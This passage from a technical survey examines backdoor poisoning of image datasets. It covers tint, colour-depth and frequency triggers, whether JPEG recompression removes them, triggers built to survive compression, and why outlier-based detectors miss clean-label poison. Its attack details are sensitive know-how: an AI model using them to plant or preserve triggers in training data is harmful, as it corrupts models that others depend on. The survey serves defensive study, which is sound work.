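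*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) found that convolutional networks were generally less affected than transformers of similar size by changes of decoder and resizing method. *SysNoise* tested the steps separately and got more mixed results. Swin transformers were among the models least affected by the decoder but also among those most affected by colour conversion.

Average accuracy can change little even when many predictions change, because new errors and new correct answers cancel out. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) compared classification across several phone models. Accuracy was similar on all of them, but in most classes about 15% of the images were labelled correctly on some phones and incorrectly on others. Those differences came from the whole chain, including the cameras, so decoders account for only part of them.

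### Channel order and orientation tags

Swapping two colour channels does far more damage than rounding. The pixel in the earlier example has red, green and blue values of about 244, 26 and 100, which make a pinkish red. If a program swaps red and blue, the pixel becomes violet.

Kantipudi, Dubey and Chakraborty (2020), in *Color Channel Perturbation Attacks for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced each channel of test images with a random mixture of all three. People could still recognise the objects, but the networks' average accuracy fell by 41%. A red–blue swap is a simple case of such mixing. It causes problems when it happens only in training or only in use. If it happens in both, it does little harm because the model learns the swapped colours.

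Orientation tags also produce large differences. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) examined the official loading code of five 3D scene reconstruction models. In October 2026, four ignored the tag. In part of one public photo collection, 40 of the 155 pictures that display as portrait would reach models that ignore the tag sideways.

In one test of 30 scenes, turning the sideways photographs upright raised Depth Anything 3's score for estimating camera positions from 0.48 to 0.75, but lowered the score of another model, π³, from 0.80 to 0.66.

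Applying the orientation tag is not a complete fix either, because it can be missing or wrong. In the original files of a second collection, ETH3D, all 34 sideways photographs were tagged as upright. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024) found that, in a collection used to identify camera models, 22 cameras stored pixels in their standard orientation and set a tag, while the others stored rotated pixels with no tag.

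A mismatch can also occur between two brands of phone. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) trained a model to estimate the cloudiness of water from Samsung photographs, then tested it on Huawei photographs. The loader ignored orientation tags, and the Huawei files had a non-standard tag value anyway. Rotating the Huawei photographs to match the Samsung ones reduced the average error from 6.98 to 6.46 units.

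### Brightness, colour and chroma subsampling

JPEG separates brightness from colour because people see fine detail mainly through brightness. The usual conversion from RGB is:

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Cb = 128 + 0.564 (B − Y)

Cr = 128 + 0.713 (R − Y)

Cb therefore measures how blue a pixel is compared with its brightness, and Cr how red it is.

Many encoders then apply chroma subsampling, which stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. In the common version, each block of 2 by 2 pixels keeps its four brightness values but shares one Cb value and one Cr value, so it takes six numbers instead of twelve. NV12, a format that many hardware decoders use, works this way and needs 12 bits per pixel rather than 24.

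Suppose all four pixels in such a block have a Cr of 140, and someone adds an offset of 8 in one of two ways.

| Change to Cr | Four values before | Stored average | Four values after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140, 140, 140, 140 | 140 | 140, 140, 140, 140 |
| Alternating +8 and −8 | 148, 132, 132, 148 | 140 | 140, 140, 140, 140 |
| Uniform +8 | 148, 148, 148, 148 | 148 | 148, 148, 148, 148 |

The alternating pattern disappears. The uniform offset survives and, after conversion back to RGB, raises red by about 11 levels and lowers green by about 6. The same alternating pattern in Y, the brightness channel, would also survive, because subsampling does not change that channel.

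This result depends on averaging. An encoder that kept only the top-left value would turn the alternating pattern into a uniform shift of 8. Nearest-neighbour scaling has the same weakness, but here it affects only colour, and the reduction in resolution is limited to a factor of two.

Decoders also differ in how they restore the missing colour values. Some copy the stored value to all four pixels, as in the table, and others blend it with the values of neighbouring blocks. The results can differ by many levels along a sharp colour edge.

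*SysNoise* measured how much accuracy models lose when Huawei's software converts images from RGB to YUV, a close relative of YCbCr, and back. ResNet-50 lost 0.09 points, but the smallest Swin transformer lost 1.21.

### A uniform tint as a trigger

*Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a tint as a trigger. The tint adds three fixed offsets to a pixel, one to each of its colour values. The researchers tinted 5% of the training images and relabelled them as the target class. The attack success rate was 97.55% on CIFAR-10 and 98.16% on ImageNet, though accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 71.67% to 69.11%.

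People recognise objects mostly by shape, and a mild tint looks like the effect of evening light or a camera's white balance. But Jiang and colleagues used numerical similarity scores, not human participants, to judge how natural the pictures looked. The wrong labels are also easier to spot than the tint. In a random sample of 100 training images, about five would be poisoned, and most of those would have labels that don't match the picture.

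The 2 by 2 example illustrates why chroma subsampling barely affects a tint. When the researchers compressed the test images as JPEGs, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 96.89%.

Subtracting each image's own average colour should work better. The average of a tinted image includes the tint, so the subtraction removes it:

(*p* + *t*) − average(*p* + *t*) = *p* − average(*p*)

Subtracting each image's average colour removes a tint exactly only in the colour space where the attacker added it, and only if no pixel value was clipped. It also removes real information, such as the orange of a sunset. Ordinary normalisation removes neither, because it subtracts the same numbers from every image. Converting to greyscale isn't a reliable defence, since a tint can also change brightness, and Jiang and colleagues report that a version of the attack works on grey images.

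They did not test subtracting the average, but they tried two random colour changes. Randomly shifting the colours of each test image gave erratic results over 50 trials, because it helped only when the shift opposed the tint. Varying hue and saturation by up to 30% during training left attack success rates of 82–97% on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger's colour space.

### Reduced colour depth as a trigger

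*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of possible values per channel from 256 to 32. Rounding changes a value of 100 to 99, for example, and moves no value by more than about 4 levels. Large smooth areas such as sky could then show bands, so it uses dithering, which spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels.

They repeated the inspection test that Nguyen and Tran had designed for warped traffic signs. Forty briefed participants answered wrongly 49.4% of the time, compared with 30.9% for the warped signs and the 50% expected from guessing. People are poor at noticing small changes in colour depth, and dithering removes the most obvious sign of such a change.

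The success rate was 99.91% on CIFAR-10, but the attacker in this study controls the training process as well as the data. Wang, Zhai and Ma explain that such a faint trigger is hard to learn with ordinary training, so they changed the training method. Their result doesn't show that someone who can only contribute images would succeed.

Any conversion that blends pixels should weaken this trigger, because blending produces values between the 32 permitted ones. For example, averaging the neighbouring permitted values 99 and 107 gives 103, which is not permitted. Smooth resizing blends pixels this way, and chroma subsampling blends their colour.

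Wang, Zhai and Ma suggest checking colour depth as a defence. The check would have to run on the original file, because resizing can hide the reduced colour depth, and it would also flag harmless pictures with few colours, such as diagrams. A curator could instead reduce every training image to 32 values with the same dithering, so that the trigger no longer sets the poisoned ones apart. Doing this only after the attacker has trained the model would backfire, because every input would then carry the trigger.

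### Fine patterns in the colour channels

*Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced FTrojan, an attack that converts a picture from RGB to YUV, adds faint ripples to the colour channels, U and V, and converts it back. With 5% of the training images altered and relabelled, the attack's success rate exceeded 99% on all five datasets. A clean-label version with a stronger trigger and additional changes to the images reached 97.69% on CIFAR-10.

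Viewers overlook the ripples because human vision is less sensitive to colour than to brightness, especially in fine detail. The evidence that U and V are the best channels for hiding them is weaker. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded more often with ripples in U and V (99.25%) than in RGB (92.05%). Wang, Yao and colleagues also state that the RGB version looks worse, but it had lower pixel error in their own measurements on every colour dataset. Pixel error treats a change in colour like an equally large change in brightness, so it doesn't show what people would notice, and the study had no human participants.

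Chroma subsampling is the obvious conversion to try against FTrojan, but alone it would weaken the trigger without reliably removing it. The trigger combines a fine ripple, about two pixels from crest to crest, with a coarser one of about four. A calculation like the one for the 2 by 2 block shows that averaging almost erases the fine ripple but leaves the coarser one at roughly half strength. Converting to greyscale would remove nearly all of the trigger, but also all colour.

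Wang, Yao and colleagues tested smoothing filters on the training images. The filters lowered the attack's success rate to between 3% and 26%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 34 points. One of the gentler filters cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to about 16% and lowered accuracy by less than five points. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so smoothing destroyed much of their detail. It would probably reduce accuracy less on larger photographs. Smoothing only the colour channels might reduce it less still, but the researchers did not try this.

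*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses similar reasoning about human vision to recommend putting more of a trigger into the blue channel. Changing blue by 10 levels changes brightness (Y) by only about 1 and Cb by about 5. If the change alternates from pixel to pixel, chroma subsampling removes the Cb part and leaves only the faint change in brightness.

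### Whether an attacker can steer decoder differences

No study seems to have poisoned a model through decoder disagreement alone. The losses in *SysNoise* are accidental results of how two programs round and approximate, and they don't push predictions in any particular direction. An attacker needs a difference that produces a chosen result. In a scaling attack, for example, a reviewer sees a cat but the model receives a dog.

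Ordinary differences between decoders offer little room for this. In the 2021 study, switching decoders or resizing methods changed pixels by at most one level, whereas the faint clean-label attacks described earlier used limits of 8 to 16 levels. An attacker could add a one-level pattern directly to the picture without a reviewer seeing it, and would not need to exploit a difference between decoders. The larger differences at colour edges might be easier to exploit, but both versions would still show almost the same picture.

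Li, Chen and Chen study a related attack, using a trigger built to survive compression, but do not test differences between decoders. Their attacker releases compressed files that the victim opens with an unmodified decoder. The attack depends on what compression preserves, and would work even if every decoder gave identical results.

Traces of image processing can influence what a model learns. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on images whose JPEG settings were correlated with their class labels. The stronger the correlation, the more sensitive the model became to traces of how an image had been made and processed. The experiment did not measure attack success, but it suggests that a model can learn to use a consistent difference between classes as a shortcut even when people cannot see the difference.

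Orientation tags give an attacker more control than rounding does. Whoever supplies a file chooses its tag, so they could store every picture of one class sideways and let the tag turn it upright for reviewers. If the loader ignored the tag, sideways pictures would be strongly correlated with that class in the training data. No known experiment has tested this. A tag can only rotate or mirror a picture, so it can't hide a different picture from reviewers.

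## Whether poison survives lossy compression

Most pipelines save each picture as a JPEG, and many pictures from the web were JPEGs already. Each save rounds the picture's values, which can erase a faint alteration. Re-encoding a whole collection to clean it takes little compute and works well against several published triggers, but some attackers design their alterations to survive compression. Also, if some classes were compressed more than others, a model can learn an unintended signal from the difference.

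### How JPEG rounds a picture

To save space, a JPEG encoder divides each of the 64 coefficients in an 8-by-8 block by a fixed number, called the step, and stores only the nearest whole number. This is quantisation. The decoder multiplies the stored number by the step again, so a coefficient *c* with step *q* comes back as:

*q* × round(*c* / *q*)

Suppose the step is 16 and a clean picture has a coefficient of 32. An attacker might raise it to 38 or to 41.

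| Coefficient before saving | Divided by 16 | Stored number | Coefficient after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (clean) | 2.00 | 2 | 32 |
| 38 | 2.38 | 2 | 32 |
| 41 | 2.56 | 3 | 48 |

The increase of 6 disappears, while the increase of 9 grows to 16. That change is still hard to see, because changing one coefficient by 16 shifts each pixel by at most 4 levels.

The starting value matters as much as the size of the change. If the clean coefficient were 38, adding 6 would give 44. The clean value would decode as 32 and the altered one as 48, so the same increase of 6 would grow to 16.

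Over many pictures, these gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a coefficient varies so widely between photographs that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between two multiples of 16. Adding 6 then pushes it over a rounding boundary in 6 cases out of 16. The rounded value rises by 16 in those cases, so the average gain is still 6. A model trained on many poisoned pictures could still learn the pattern.

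Compression is more likely to erase changes to fine detail, because most fine-detail coefficients in ordinary photographs are close to zero. Adding 6 to zero gives 6, which rounds back to zero in almost every picture. Encoders also tend to use larger rounding steps for fine detail, since people are least likely to notice its loss. Many faint triggers consist of fine detail because people are unlikely to notice it, so compression easily removes them.

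The quality setting, usually a number from 1 to 100, scales all the steps, and a lower number means larger steps. Colour usually loses more than brightness, partly because of chroma subsampling.

Saving a JPEG again with the same quantization steps and block positions changes little, because the coefficients are already multiples of the steps. Different steps can erase an alteration or enlarge it. If a coefficient is 32 in the clean picture and 48 in the altered one, a step of 20 rounds both to 40, which erases the difference. A step of 10 rounds them to 30 and 50, which increases the difference from 16 to 20. Cropping the picture before the second save moves the block boundaries, which makes the result harder for an attacker to predict.

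### Published triggers after compression

The evidence for re-encoding as a defence comes from experiments with triggers that weren't designed to survive it. Li, Chen and Chen tested three described earlier: FTrojan's ripples in the colour channels, BppAttack's reduced colour depth and WaNet's slight warp. They compressed both clean and poisoned images with either JPEG or a learned codec, a neural network trained to compress images. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for two classifiers.

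| Trigger | Learned codec, ResNet18 | JPEG, ResNet18 | JPEG, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 12.5% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| BppAttack | 44.2% | 43.9% | 13.0% |
| WaNet | 77.6% | 73.3% | 17.4% |

FTrojan and BppAttack both exceeded a 99% attack success rate on CIFAR-10 in their original studies. A model without a backdoor would assign about a tenth of a balanced ten-class test set to any given class, so FTrojan's 11% probably means almost nothing was left of the backdoor. On traffic signs, its success rate was still about 30% with JPEG and ResNet18.

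WaNet did best, probably because a warp moves edges, and compression has to preserve edges for the picture to look right. But its success rate depended heavily on the classifier, falling from 73% to 17% when MobileNetV2 replaced ResNet18. These figures are not a fair comparison of the triggers, because the attackers poisoned 5% of the images with FTrojan, 10% with WaNet and 20% with BppAttack.

Compression with the learned codec also weakened clean-label attacks. Two that use optimised faint patterns succeeded on only 10.0% and 17.3% of traffic signs after compression.

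JPEG was even more effective against Yang and colleagues' regular pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel. Without compression, the pattern's success rate was 95.72% on CIFAR-10 and 83.76% on a subset of ImageNet. At JPEG qualities of 50, 75 and 85, it was below 1% on both datasets, even when the test images carried a stronger trigger than the training images. Yang and colleagues attribute this to quantisation removing fine detail.

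Compression reduced accuracy more on small images. On CIFAR-10 (32 pixels wide), clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.4% at quality 85 and to 89.7% at quality 50. On the ImageNet subset (224 pixels wide), it fell from 69.9% to 69.5% and 68.0%. For photographs of ordinary size, compression at quality 85 therefore looks like a worthwhile defense against this trigger.

Compression at quality 95 did not stop the attack: the trigger still succeeded 45% of the time on CIFAR-10 at its original strength, and 89% of the time when the attacker doubled its strength at test time. img2dataset, the downloader described at the start, re-encodes at quality 95 by default. It also shrinks most pictures first, and a large reduction with a smoothing method should average the trigger away, but this would not help with pictures that arrive at their final size.

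Yang and colleagues also tried a coarser version of the pattern, with 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 instead of 20. At quality 75, it succeeded 24% of the time at its original strength and 95% of the time at double strength. At quality 50, the rates were 3% and 53%. Re-encoding still weakened the attack, but an attacker who poisoned more images and used a more visible trigger at test time could recover much of the lost success rate.

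### Triggers made for compression

The faint triggers above have to survive an encoder that the attacker doesn't control. Li, Chen and Chen instead considered an attacker who does the encoding. Some encoders can use more bits for chosen parts of a picture, for example to keep a face sharper than the background. The researchers used this feature to make some regions slightly sharper than others in a fixed pattern, which acts as the trigger. Any standard decoder can open the resulting file.

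With JPEG, this attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations of four classifiers and three datasets, and at least 97.2% of the time in the other. Accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a clean model. The main experiments poisoned 5% of the images, but poisoning 2% still gave a 98.9% success rate on CIFAR-10 with the learned codec. The poisoned JPEGs were only about 2.5% larger than ordinary ones on average, so checking file sizes would be unlikely to expose them.

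The same idea can preserve an existing trigger if the encoder uses more bits where the trigger is. This raised FTrojan's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.5% to 94.9%, and the success rates of the two clean-label attacks on traffic signs to 45% and 50%. This version requires a learned codec that can vary the number of bits almost pixel by pixel, so the result does not show that FTrojan could survive ordinary JPEG compression.

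The researchers compressed their traffic-sign images again as JPEGs to test whether the poison would survive if a curator re-encoded every image on arrival as a precaution. The coarse and fine patterns in the table are versions of the sharp-and-soft trigger with larger and smaller regions, respectively.

| Quality of the extra JPEG save | Preserved FTrojan | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern | Clean accuracy, fine pattern |
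|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra save | 89.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 90 | 25.6% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| 75 | 17.9% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| 50 | 10.8% | 79.6% | 73.3% | 90.0% |

The extra save largely disabled FTrojan, but the newer attack still worked most of the time. Even at quality 50, which lowered accuracy by nine points, the fine pattern succeeded on nearly three-quarters of the test images. The figures in the top row match those for the learned codec, so the images were probably compressed with that codec and then saved as JPEG, rather than saved as JPEG twice.

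Blurring every training image gave similar results. A strong blur reduced the fine pattern's success rate to 80.7% and the coarse pattern's to 96.2%. The researchers do not report how much accuracy the model lost in this test.

### What the attacker has to control

These results depend on the attacker controlling how the poisoned files are encoded. This is possible for someone who releases a finished dataset, or for a contributor whose files the curator keeps unchanged. The attacker does not need to encode the clean images, since the attack still succeeded every time when the researchers replaced some or all of them with uncompressed ones.

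The experiments also used images of only 64 by 64 pixels, and the robustness tests covered recompression, blur and noise but not shrinking, which is the step most likely to defeat this trigger. If a pipeline reduces a photograph from 4,032 pixels to 256, it discards fine detail everywhere, so the sharp and soft regions should look much the same. An attacker who merely posts photographs online and waits for a crawler is therefore much less likely to succeed than the table suggests.

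Knowing the codec also helps an attacker design a trigger that survives someone else's compression. Li, Chen and Chen redesigned one of the clean-label triggers for one learned codec, which raised its success rate from 23.5% to 67.5%. When they compressed the images with a different learned codec, the same trigger succeeded only 11.1% of the time. This result covers only one trigger and one pair of codecs, but it suggests that an operator gains some protection by varying the exact encoding settings or not publishing them.

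A defender can also look for traces the encoding leaves. The table shows how well the simple frequency detector mentioned earlier did on different patterns. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern | Coarse pattern | 86.9% |
| Fine pattern | Fine pattern | 71.0% |
| Preserved FTrojan | Preserved FTrojan | 58.7% |
| Fine pattern | Coarse pattern | 60.5% |
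| Fine pattern | Preserved FTrojan | 52.5% |

The coarse pattern survives re-encoding better but is easier to detect, so an attacker has to trade durability against stealth. Detection is much less accurate on patterns the defender hasn't seen before. Even the best result would be awkward in practice, because the detector would flag about 131,000 of every million clean images if its errors fell equally on clean and poisoned ones. However, the detector was a simple linear one, and a better one might detect unfamiliar patterns more accurately.

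### Perturbations that protect images from training

Some people alter their own pictures so that models cannot learn from them, including artists who want to stop image generators from copying their work. The alterations are faint and cover the whole picture, much like the triggers above, so attempts to remove them provide a separate test of what compression can do. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) proposed compression as a countermeasure to perturbations meant to make a whole dataset useless for training.

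Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*. Textual inversion teaches an existing image generator a new object from a handful of pictures. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent one new word and leaves the generator unchanged. If the pictures carry a protective perturbation, the new word produces something other than the object.

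The researchers applied six kinds of perturbation to pictures of 101 subjects, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them, and measured how similar its output was to the clean originals. They tried compressing the perturbed pictures as JPEGs at quality 25, alone and with two changes to the training. Stable Diffusion learns by predicting noise added to a picture, and the perturbations mostly interfere when little noise has been added. The researchers therefore trained it only on heavily noised pictures. They also ignored prediction errors outside the subject.

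| Treatment of the perturbed pictures | Average similarity to the originals |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| JPEG | 0.37 |
| JPEG and heavily noised versions only | 0.43 |
| JPEG and errors on the object only | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.46 |

The full combination scored 0.46, the same as clean pictures without any treatment. JPEG alone recovered about 64% of the score lost to the perturbations. Two methods that regenerate the pictures with a diffusion model scored far lower, at 0.19 and 0.24, although they need much more computation.

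Styborski and colleagues also examined how JPEG compression changes the perturbation. Before compression, most pixels were brighter or darker than in the original by nearly the allowed limit. Afterwards, the distribution of differences had a single peak around zero, much like random noise. The images still differed from the originals, but no longer in the pattern that had misled training.

This is good evidence that compression weakens faint perturbations, but it applies only partly to backdoors. A quality of 25 is far harsher than most pipelines use, and the loss of detail might matter more to a classifier than it did here. A backdoor can also still work after some damage if the model learns the association from enough pictures. A protective perturbation has to spoil training wherever someone uses the picture, whereas a backdoor attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time.

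Faint changes sometimes survive milder compression. In *FAIRP*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that a question-answering system would retrieve them from its database instead of relevant ones. The system then lacked the evidence it needed and gave wrong answers. The researchers processed the altered pictures from 100 successful attacks in four ways.

| Processing | Attacks that still worked (of 100) |
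|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 85 | 93 |
| Slight blur | 95 |
| Cropping 3% from the edges and restoring the size | 96 |
| Shrinking to 90% and restoring the size | 74 |

The test did not train a model on these pictures, so it provides no direct evidence about poisoned training data. The attackers also had full access to the retrieval model and aimed to beat competing pictures by a comfortable margin, so their attack may have been able to withstand some damage. Still, JPEG compression at quality 85 had almost completely removed Yang and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel trigger, so a setting that works against one alteration may do little against another. A slight change of size weakened the retrieval attack more than compression did.

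### When compression history becomes a signal

Compression can also add information to a dataset. Suppose a curator gets pictures of airliners from an agency that saves JPEGs with a step of 16 for some coefficient, and pictures of fighter jets from one that uses a step of 4. In the decoded airliner pictures, that coefficient is always close to a multiple of 16. In the fighter jet pictures, it can also be 4, 12 or 20. A model can use a value of 20 as a sign of a fighter jet, although no person would see anything unusual in the picture.

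Re-encoding every picture with a quantization step of 16 removes this clue, because a value of 20 becomes 16. Re-encoding with a step of 4 preserves it, because every multiple of 16 is also a multiple of 4. Files with the same final format and quality can therefore still show differences from earlier compression.

*Invisible Shortcuts* tested how strongly a model picks up such differences. The researchers recompressed all of ImageNet's training pictures using 22 JPEG settings (11 quality levels from 75 to 95, each with two kinds of chroma subsampling) and randomly assigned one setting to each class. They made several versions of the dataset, varying the share of pictures that used their class's setting from none to all and giving the rest a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version.

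A simple classifier was trained to predict the JPEG setting of new pictures from the network's internal features. It did little better than guessing when the settings of the network's training pictures had been random, and it improved the more closely those settings had followed the classes. Predictions of how much a picture had been resized and which company had made the camera also improved, so the network seems to have become more sensitive to processing traces in general.

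When class and compression setting were strongly linked, the network's accuracy also fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same class-based rule as the training set. An operator who sets aside part of a collection for testing could therefore get a misleadingly high score from a model that relies partly on compression traces. Tying the amount of resizing to the class had similar effects.

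Existing datasets contain weak links of this kind that nobody planted. The association between class and JPEG settings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.047 in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Models trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to processing traces. This would be expected if models learn these links, but the two groups of models also differed slightly in how they were trained.

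These experiments had no attacker, but others have deliberately used compression traces as triggers. The attacker compresses the poisoned images and leaves the clean ones uncompressed, so the traces mark the poison. Li, Chen and Chen tested two such attacks after putting all the images through the same further compression, and the attacks succeeded only 23.2% and 27.1% of the time on CIFAR-10. For one attack they used a simplified version that did not adjust the compression and the classifier together, so the original might have succeeded more often. Even so, compressing all the images in the same way is an obvious countermeasure to a trigger that depends on compressing only some of them.

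Saving all the training images with the same JPEG settings may not remove every compression trace. *Invisible Shortcuts* also trained models on computer-generated pictures that had all been saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The simple classifier still identified the JPEG setting of new pictures 29.9% of the time, which was similar to its result for real photographs and higher than the 17% or so expected from guessing. The paper suggests that image generators may reproduce traces from the photographs they learned from.

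Changes to training can help when a collection's history is unknown. Adding random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur lowered the success rate of reading the JPEG setting from 37.3% to 30.7%. The researchers also compared the model's accuracy when the correct examples shared the test picture's JPEG setting with its accuracy when the wrong examples did. The gap, which measures how far a matching setting could pull the model towards the wrong class, shrank from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3%.

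Adding a small correction layer to the finished model reduced the gap further. The layer was trained to hide the JPEG setting while keeping the other features. With both measures, the gap was 0.3 points and accuracy was 76.5%. These results apply to the weak links between class and compression history already present in ImageNet. An attacker who gave every picture in a class the same compression history would create a much stronger link, and the experiments did not test whether the same measures would be enough against it.

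## Why automated cleaning lets poisoned images through

A poisoned image that survives conversion still has to get past automated filters. Most filters check quality, but researchers have also built detectors specifically for poison. These detectors work well against some attacks but rely on assumptions that other attacks violate.

### What common filters measure

| Filter | What it measures | Why a poisoned image can pass |
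|---|---|---|
| File validity | Whether the file decodes and matches its declared type | It is a normal image file |
| Size | Number of pixels and proportions | It can be as large as any other photograph |
| Duplication | Whether the collection already holds the same or nearly the same picture | Each poisoned image can be a different photograph |
| Image-text similarity | How well the picture matches its caption | In clean-label poisoning, the caption is correct |
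| Aesthetic score | A model's estimate of how people would rate the picture's appearance | A faint trigger barely changes its appearance |
| Distance from the class | How far the picture lies from others with the same label | The poison may not be unusual |

Image-text similarity filters commonly use a CLIP model, which learns from captioned pictures to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers. The filter compares the two lists and rejects the pair if their similarity is below a threshold, say 0.28. A photograph of an airliner captioned "airliner" might score 0.31, and 0.30 after someone adds a small magenta square, so it passes both times. A photograph of a fighter jet with the same caption might score 0.25 and fail. The filter can therefore catch some wrong labels, but it is unlikely to catch clean-label poison, because the caption still matches the picture.

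The first five filters in the table measure quality, meaning how useful an image is likely to be. A poison detector instead estimates whether someone altered the image to change what the model does. A quality filter should reject a blurred holiday photo that nobody has tampered with and accept a sharp photo of an airliner with a trigger, which a poison detector should catch.

Quality filtering can increase the share of poisoned images. Suppose 100 images in a million are poisoned, and a strict filter keeps 30% of the clean images but 90% of the poisoned ones, because the attacker started from good photographs. That leaves 299,970 clean images and 90 poisoned ones. The filter has removed ten poisoned images, but the poisoned share of the dataset has tripled from 0.01% to 0.03%. If the operator trains for the same number of steps, the model will train on poisoned images three times as often.

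These rates are invented, but the same rule applies to any filter. Filtering multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean images by the rate at which the filter keeps poisoned images divided by the rate at which it keeps clean ones. A lower share of poison is not always safer, though. Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data could strengthen the poison in small models.

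### The argument for removing outliers

Many poison detectors look for outliers, or examples that differ from the rest of the data. The argument for removing them has three premises:

1. Poison is unusual.
2. The features that the detector compares reveal what is unusual about it.
3. A threshold separates poison from rare but honest data.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe these defences in a common form. The defender gives every training example a score and discards the highest-scoring ones, for instance the top 5% of each class. They tested five scores:

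- the distance from the average of the class
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes
- the training loss, which is how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example
- how much of the example lies outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data
- the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

### Poison that looks ordinary

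Koh and colleagues showed that poisoned data can harm a model without being unusual, although data that closely resembles clean data might be expected to have little effect. Their attackers added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded 5% of each class, which would have been enough to remove all the poison. The attacks still raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

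Poisoned images get through partly because the detector compares each example with a dataset that already contains the poison. If six poisoned examples lie close together, each has five near neighbours, so they all get ordinary nearest-neighbour scores, however far they are from the clean data. A class average is harder to distort with 3% of the data, but the researchers also found damaging examples that stayed within the permitted distance of it. Training loss did not help either, because a model can fit poisoned examples well.

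The same outlier scores detected earlier attacks, whose designers had not planned for such defences. Outlier removal is therefore still useful against attackers who don't plan for it.

These error rates come from text data and simple linear classifiers, and the attackers knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. They also aimed to make the model less accurate overall, which an ordinary test would reveal. The study shows that harmful data doesn't have to look unusual, but it is weaker evidence about how well detectors find image backdoors.

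### Looking inside the trained network

How well a detector finds poisoned images depends heavily on which features it compares. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, while a small trigger changes only a few, so comparing pixels can miss the trigger. Two methods from 2018 therefore train a network on the suspect data and compare its internal representations of the images.

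*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a method that examines one class at a time. It gives each image the score ((*r* − *r̄*)·*v*)², where *r* is the network's representation of the image, *r̄* is the class average and *v* is the direction in which the representations vary most. Suppose some of the "bird" images are really planes with a trigger. Only the trigger accounts for their label, so the network learns to represent it strongly, and the poisoned images stand out along *v*. The defender estimates the largest plausible number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network.

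On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. Removing outliers left between 0 and 57 of the poisoned images. Even where 57 remained, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The same outlier calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if the averages of the clean and poisoned representations are far enough apart:

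|average(clean) − average(poisoned)|² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be at least 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poisoned, and 77σ apart if 0.1% is. It is therefore hardest to obtain when poison is rare, although the method may still work when the averages are closer.

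*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that reduces the output of the network's last hidden layer to ten numbers per image and then splits each class into two groups. When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, the groups matched the clean and poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for grouping the raw pixels. On traffic signs, the split was perfect when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. The researchers could not plant a backdoor in the traffic-sign model by poisoning 10% or less, so this experiment did not test the method at those lower rates.

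In both studies, the attacker gave the poisoned images wrong labels. Training puts much less pressure on a network to single out a trigger when the label is already correct. The clean-label experiments in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied spectral signatures to classes of about 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned. The method flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Random selection would have caught about 17. The poisoned images must have looked more typical than many of the clean ones. The method failed on these pairs even though the defender had the advantage of knowing which class to search.

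Geiping and colleagues got a similar result with their own clean-label attack. They altered 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10. An outlier filter then removed 248 poisoned images and 252 clean ones on average, leaving about 1,750 poisoned images in the dataset. If the filter searched only the poisoned class, as these totals suggest, removing 500 images from it at random would have caught about 200 poisoned ones. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes such failures to an assumption behind several kinds of filter that poisoned data lies far from clean data.

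### Where to set the threshold

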